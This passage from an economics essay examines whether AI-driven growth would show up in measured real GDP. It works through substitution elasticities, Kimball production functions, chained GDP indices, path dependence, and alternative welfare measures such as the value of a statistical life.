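Computing has followed this pattern at times. Trammell describes Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people were running out of uses for it. Recently, new uses have come faster. Patel says an Nvidia H100 chip costs more to rent now than three years ago, although better chips are available. AI that could design new products itself might bring new uses even faster.

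People can also move their demand from in-person to digital goods, as when they watch a concert at home or see a doctor by video. When a new digital good replaces an in-person one, σ rises, and estimates from before the good existed will be too low. A digital replacement for a hot meal or a hip operation is harder to imagine. New inventions may also need in-person work, as cars and smartphones did when people had to build the factories and roads. The Mongolian example therefore shows that new goods prevent satiation in general, but not that they prevent it in goods made on a computer.

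Thompson and colleagues offer a different reply, which does not rely on new goods. They describe a production function in which no single kind of work can hold back growth, even though the different kinds are imperfect substitutes. It belongs to a family named after the economist Miles Kimball. Output Y is the number that satisfies

Σ k(X_i/Y) = 1

where X_i is the quantity of each kind of work or good. The function k rises ever more slowly, from 0 at 0 to 1 at 1, and its slope at 0 is finite. If one good grows while the others stay fixed, the others become tiny relative to Y and their terms disappear from the sum. Y then grows in proportion to the abundant good.

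If k(x) = 2x/(1 + x) and two goods start at one unit each and share spending equally, σ is 2 at the start. A thousandfold increase in digital goods then raises output 335-fold with the Kimball function, compared with 266-fold with a CES function with σ = 2. Prices differ more. With the CES function, the price of in-person goods relative to digital goods rises 32-fold and would keep rising if digital goods grew further. With the Kimball function, it never exceeds four times its starting level.

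Thompson and colleagues conclude that growth could continue without limit even if AI took over only some kinds of work, as long as those kinds could make output grow on their own. The mathematics is correct, and it shows that people's taste for human athletes or musicians need not cap the economy. But it doesn't establish that the kinds of work that can be done on a computer would be enough. In the example, people with an almost unlimited supply of digital goods would never give up more than four units of them for one more unit of in-person goods, which is hard to believe when the in-person good is nursing care they need.

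## Whether real GDP would record the gain

Barnett and most of the other forecasters call their models' output, Y, GDP. But the statisticians who publish GDP do not observe Y. They collect data on spending and prices for thousands of goods and services, and combine them into a growth rate using their own formula. An accurate projection of Y could therefore differ from the figures a government would publish, and even a projection that matched those figures could be wrong about how much better off people would be.

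### How statisticians calculate real GDP

Over a very short period, real GDP growth is the average growth in the quantities of all goods, weighted by spending:

g = Σ w_i·g_i

Here g_i is the growth rate of good i and w_i is its current share of spending.

Prices change over a year, so statisticians have to choose which prices to use. *Estimating Methods*, a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), illustrates this with fruit. In one year people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents. In the next they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents. Fruit output rises by 20 per cent at the first year's prices but only 6 per cent at the second year's. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two calculations, which gives 12.7 per cent. It repeats this for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together, a procedure called chaining.

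Chaining matters a lot for a change as large as the one in Barnett's projection. Suppose remote work grows a thousandfold, σ is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs. Comparing the start directly with the end would show output rising 341-fold at the old prices and by 0.05 per cent at the new ones. The geometric mean of these two growth factors is about 18, whereas the formula gives 1.51. The formula also gives 341 for perfect substitutes, because using today's prices throughout means valuing the thousandth hour of remote work as highly as the first.

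The next table chains the same economy year by year while remote work doubles annually and non-remote work stays fixed.

| Year | Remote work | Remote work's share of spending | Real GDP growth over the year | Chained real GDP | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34% | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 22% | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11% | 13% | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 8 | 6% | 7% | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 16 | 3% | 4% | 1.54 | 1.47 |
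| 5 | 32 | 1.6% | 2% | 1.57 | 1.49 |

Each doubling of remote work adds less to real GDP than the one before, because remote work's weight shrinks under the cost-share rule. Chained GDP is slightly higher than Y because a year is a long interval between links when a quantity doubles. With monthly data, the two would be almost equal.

If the formula describes what people want, they really gain very little from the fifth doubling, so the shrinking weight is not in itself a flaw.

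### When real GDP matches Y

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives a short proof that growth in the index equals growth in Y under certain conditions. Suppose Y has constant returns to scale and prices are proportional to marginal contributions, so that good i's price is proportional to Y_i, the extra Y from one more unit. If x_i is the quantity of good i, its share of spending is Y_i·x_i / Σ Y_j·x_j. With constant returns, the sum in the denominator equals Y itself, a result known as Euler's theorem. Therefore

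g = Σ w_i·g_i = Σ Y_i·x_i·g_i / Y

Since x_i·g_i is the absolute change in good i, the numerator is the total change in Y, and g is Y's growth rate.

If Y stands for people's satisfaction, constant returns mean that preferences are homothetic. Everyone must also have the same preferences, or no single function describes what people want. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of AI companies, and the owners bought different things, the weights would change even if nobody's tastes did. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, note that the change in a consumer's chained real consumption equals the change in welfare if, and only if, preferences are homothetic and stable over time.

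Barnett can therefore call Y "GDP" without contradicting himself, because the formula assumes all of this. Real households don't behave that way, and the two households in the earlier example with a limit on digital goods show how real GDP can misstate the gain. For the one that tires of digital goods faster, unlimited digital goods are worth 43 per cent more of everything, but chained real GDP would overstate the gain, rising by 52 per cent. For the one that tires of in-person goods faster, they are worth 169 per cent more of everything, and real GDP would rise by only 130 per cent.

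### Path dependence

Without common, homothetic preferences, real GDP also depends on the order in which the gains arrive. Suppose that digital goods grow tenfold and in-person goods double for the household that tires of digital goods faster. Real GDP rises 2.8-fold if AI makes digital goods abundant before robots double the in-person goods, but 2.3-fold if the robots come first, even though the household ends up with the same goods. Doubling in-person goods adds more to real GDP when it happens second, because they take 95 per cent of spending once digital goods are abundant but only 66 per cent before.

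Real GDP could end up higher even if everyone had only what they started with. If the quantity of digital goods rose, then the quantity of in-person goods rose, and then both fell back to their original levels in the same order, real GDP would be 22 per cent higher. This cannot happen with a CES function.

Baqaee and Burstein estimate how much such effects could have mattered in the past. American total factor productivity grew by 60 per cent between 1947 and 2014 by the chained measure, and would have grown by 78 per cent if industries had kept their 1947 weights. If spending moved towards slow-growing industries only because relative prices changed, 60 per cent is also the right figure for welfare. If it moved only because people became richer or their tastes changed, the welfare figure is 46 per cent judged by the preferences of 2014 and 78 per cent judged by those of 1947. The 2014 figure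 is lower because people now care more about services, which were relatively cheap in 1947, so by their standards life in 1947 was better than the chained figures imply.

The gap between 60 and 46 per cent amounts to about 0.14 percentage points of growth a year, which is small enough to ignore in a forecast for the next few years. But productivity less than doubled over the period measured, so the gap gives little idea of the error over a change of several hundredfold.

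### Food and string quartets

In an essay published in August 2026, Trammell argues that real GDP is a poor guide to which of several possible technological futures would be better. The main example starts with an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once there are a noticeable number of performances, that number grows by 1 per cent a year. There is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from each good, and their total satisfaction is the sum of what they get from the two. Food production continues as before, so the invention can only make people better off.

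Real GDP growth nevertheless falls, from 4.6 per cent a year when quartets take a tenth of spending to 3 per cent when they take half. Because food output grows faster, people tire of extra food sooner, so quartets' share of spending keeps rising and growth falls towards 1 per cent.

The difference in GDP levels becomes very large. Suppose that both goods are already plentiful and that each one's marginal utility falls by 2 per cent when its quantity rises by 1 per cent. In the century after quartets reach half of spending, real GDP rises about fivefold. In an economy that never invented them, it rises more than 130-fold over the same century, even though people there have the same amount of food and no music. If the first economy then lost its quartets, its real GDP would fall even further below the other's, although both would have the same amount of food.

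The food-only economy also illustrates the opposite case, in which GDP explodes without a similar rise in prosperity. If food production grew a hundred times faster, real GDP would too, but people's satisfaction would only approach its limit sooner. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the historical example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836, when no quantity of the goods on sale could have replaced an antibiotic.

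### Prosperity without a GDP explosion

These examples resemble the Baumol effect, which economists usually apply to work that only people can do. Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that the effect can also occur after AI has automated everything. In its example, utility is ln x_1 + x_2, and at first people can make only good 1, whose quantity grows by 2 per cent a year. Full automation then raises productivity growth to 30 per cent and makes good 2 possible. For 14 years people put all their extra capacity into good 2, until it takes 66 of every 67 dollars they spend. After that, productivity in good 1 grows by 100 per cent a year and productivity in good 2 stops growing. Real GDP then grows by 100/67, or 1.5 per cent a year, which is slower than the original 2 per cent. Without good 2, real GDP would have grown by 100 per cent a year,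 but people would have been much worse off.

The result depends on good 2 stalling, but many new goods grow quickly. Semiconductors, for example, have grown much faster than musical performances. Trammell gives two reasons why variety might still slow measured growth. Researchers who work on more goods have less time for each, and producers who learn by doing may improve slowly while a good is new and they make little of it.

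In another of Trammell's models, real GDP grows at a constant rate even without slow goods. Every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, each at its own date, and people spend only on goods that are less than one period away from that date. Similarly, anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on newer books. In the model, a good that is i periods away has a spending share of −4i·ln i (strictly a density, since there is a continuum of goods) and grows at a rate of −1/(i·ln i). Multiplying the two gives 4 for every good, so real GDP grows at a rate of 4 per period. If a period is a century, that is 4 per cent a year, even though the supply of every good explodes.

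In a comment on the 2025 post, Jess Riedel objected that the two-good example was still the Baumol effect, produced by the shape of the utility function, and that the past was therefore a reasonable guide. If AI sped up every kind of production equally, GDP growth would normally speed up too. Trammell agreed that it was "basically Baumol", but replied that a technology able to automate everything would probably also change which goods people could make. Riedel's point is a good reason to doubt that measured growth would slow just as AI arrived. It does not rule out a large gap between GDP and prosperity decades later, when people might mostly be buying things that do not exist today.

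In the 2025 discussion, Trammell said it would be surprising if new goods alone outweighed the direct effect of automation. The 2026 essay treats extremely fast growth as a natural central case if robots can make everything, including more robots. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so robots might too. But Trammell also gives a chance of about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Including the slower scenarios under full automation, Trammell gives a one-half chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. That would be 20 to 30 per cent a year, about what Barnett's tenfold expansion within a decade requires.

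### Ordinary measurement problems

Most complaints about GDP concern missing or inaccurate data. A restaurant meal counts towards GDP, but the same meal cooked at home does not. Free software has no price, so spending on it doesn't measure its value. Trammell calls these "merely measurement issues", because statisticians could in principle solve them. The GDP-B project, for instance, asks people how much money they would accept to give up free online products. American statisticians adjust for better quality using regressions that relate a product's price to its features. Real GDP would depend on the path even with perfect data, because that problem lies in the weights. Baqaee and Burstein also distinguish this problem from measurement issues.

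For remote work, however, the ordinary problems might distort the measurement more at first. BEA usually calculates a quantity by dividing spending by a price index. When a household stops paying an accountant and uses a nearly free AI service instead, spending on accounting falls. Statisticians will record more accounting only if their index treats the change as a fall in the price of the same service, rather than treating the AI service as an unrelated new product.

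In the earlier example of a thousandfold increase at σ = 0.5, real GDP should rise by 51 per cent. If the price index left out the entire fall in the price of remote work relative to other work, published real GDP would instead fall by 34 per cent. Statisticians would be unlikely to miss the entire fall, but the lower σ is, the more the published figure depends on their measuring this price correctly.

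### Why forecasters still use GDP

Countries with a higher GDP per person are usually better places to live. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) built a welfare index from consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality, and found that it was highly correlated with GDP per person. But Western Europe was closer to American living standards than its GDP suggested, while many African and Latin American countries were further behind because of shorter lives and greater inequality. Jones and Klenow also found that welfare grew by an average of 3.1 per cent a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, while income grew by 2.1 per cent.

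Trammell accepts these correlations but denies that they help anyone choose between technological futures. In a world where each new invention grows more slowly than all earlier ones, inventing more would always lower long-run GDP growth. Richer countries would still have more of every available good, recessions would still be bad, and later centuries would still be better than earlier ones. The familiar correlations would therefore hold even though the future with the fastest GDP growth would be the worst. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that we live in such a world.

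GDP is also useful for purposes that have little to do with welfare. *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?* (Hulten and Nakamura, 2022) describes it as a closely watched indicator of the economy's current health and an "indispensable tool". Over a few years, while people mostly buy the same kinds of goods, the path hardly matters. GDP therefore suits a projection to 2030 much better than a claim that output will eventually rise 300-fold.

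### What else a forecaster could report

Going back to fixed prices would make the problem worse. Riedel gives the example of transistors. If one cost about $1,000 in 1949, the nearly 10^21 that factories now make each year would be worth almost 10^24 dollars at that price. (Riedel's own figure is a thousand times higher.) Either figure would vastly overstate how much the economy has grown.

A forecaster could instead report quantities by sector, such as homes built, operations performed and hours of legal advice. A reader could then see that the pessimistic projection, in which GDP rises by half, contains a thousand times as much remote work and hardly any more nursing. These figures should stay separate, because BEA warns that components of real GDP in chained dollars do not add up to the total and exaggerate the importance of goods whose prices are falling fast. In the example with σ =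 0.5, remote work would come to 340 at today's prices, while total real GDP would be 1.51.

Reporting spending shares at current prices would also help, because they show which goods further growth has to come from. They are easier to check than Y and, like computers' share of income, can be used to test the assumed σ.

To measure how much better off people would be, a forecaster has to estimate what they would pay for the change, or how much more of today's goods they would value as much as the change. Either estimate requires an assumption about how demand changes with income and a choice of whose preferences to use. Today's preferences and those of richer people in the future can give very different answers, as the American productivity figures show, so it would be sensible to report both.

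Trammell and Jones propose a measure that needs no list of goods. It uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept one more death per 10,000 workers, the value is $10 million. In theory this value equals the utility people expect from the rest of their lives divided by the utility of one more dollar. Multiplying it by the utility of a dollar therefore gives lifetime utility. Interest rates reveal how fast the utility of a dollar is changing, which leads to

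growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ_t − i

In this formula, i is the interest rate and ρ_t, which is unrelated to the substitution parameter ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future. Any new good that makes life more worth living should raise the value of a statistical life, whether or not it has a price.

In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones put the average growth in the value of a statistical life between 1940 and 2024 at 6.0 per cent a year, the discount rate at 1 per cent and the interest rate at 4.7 per cent. On these figures, lifetime utility grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or about sevenfold over the period, whereas conventional calculations from consumption give roughly a doubling. But the same figures imply that lifetime utility fell by 0.5 per cent a year from 1980 to 2024, which is hard to believe of a period that brought longer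 lives and the internet. The result is also very sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate is 4 percentage points above the return on Treasury bills, they find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

People might also come to value survival more for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, quotes the economists' own example of people who stop believing in a heavenly afterlife.

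Using this measure in a forecast would be harder still, because rapid growth would probably change interest rates. If automation raised interest rates by 10 percentage points, the value of a statistical life would have to grow 10 percentage points faster per year to keep the estimated growth in lifetime utility the same.
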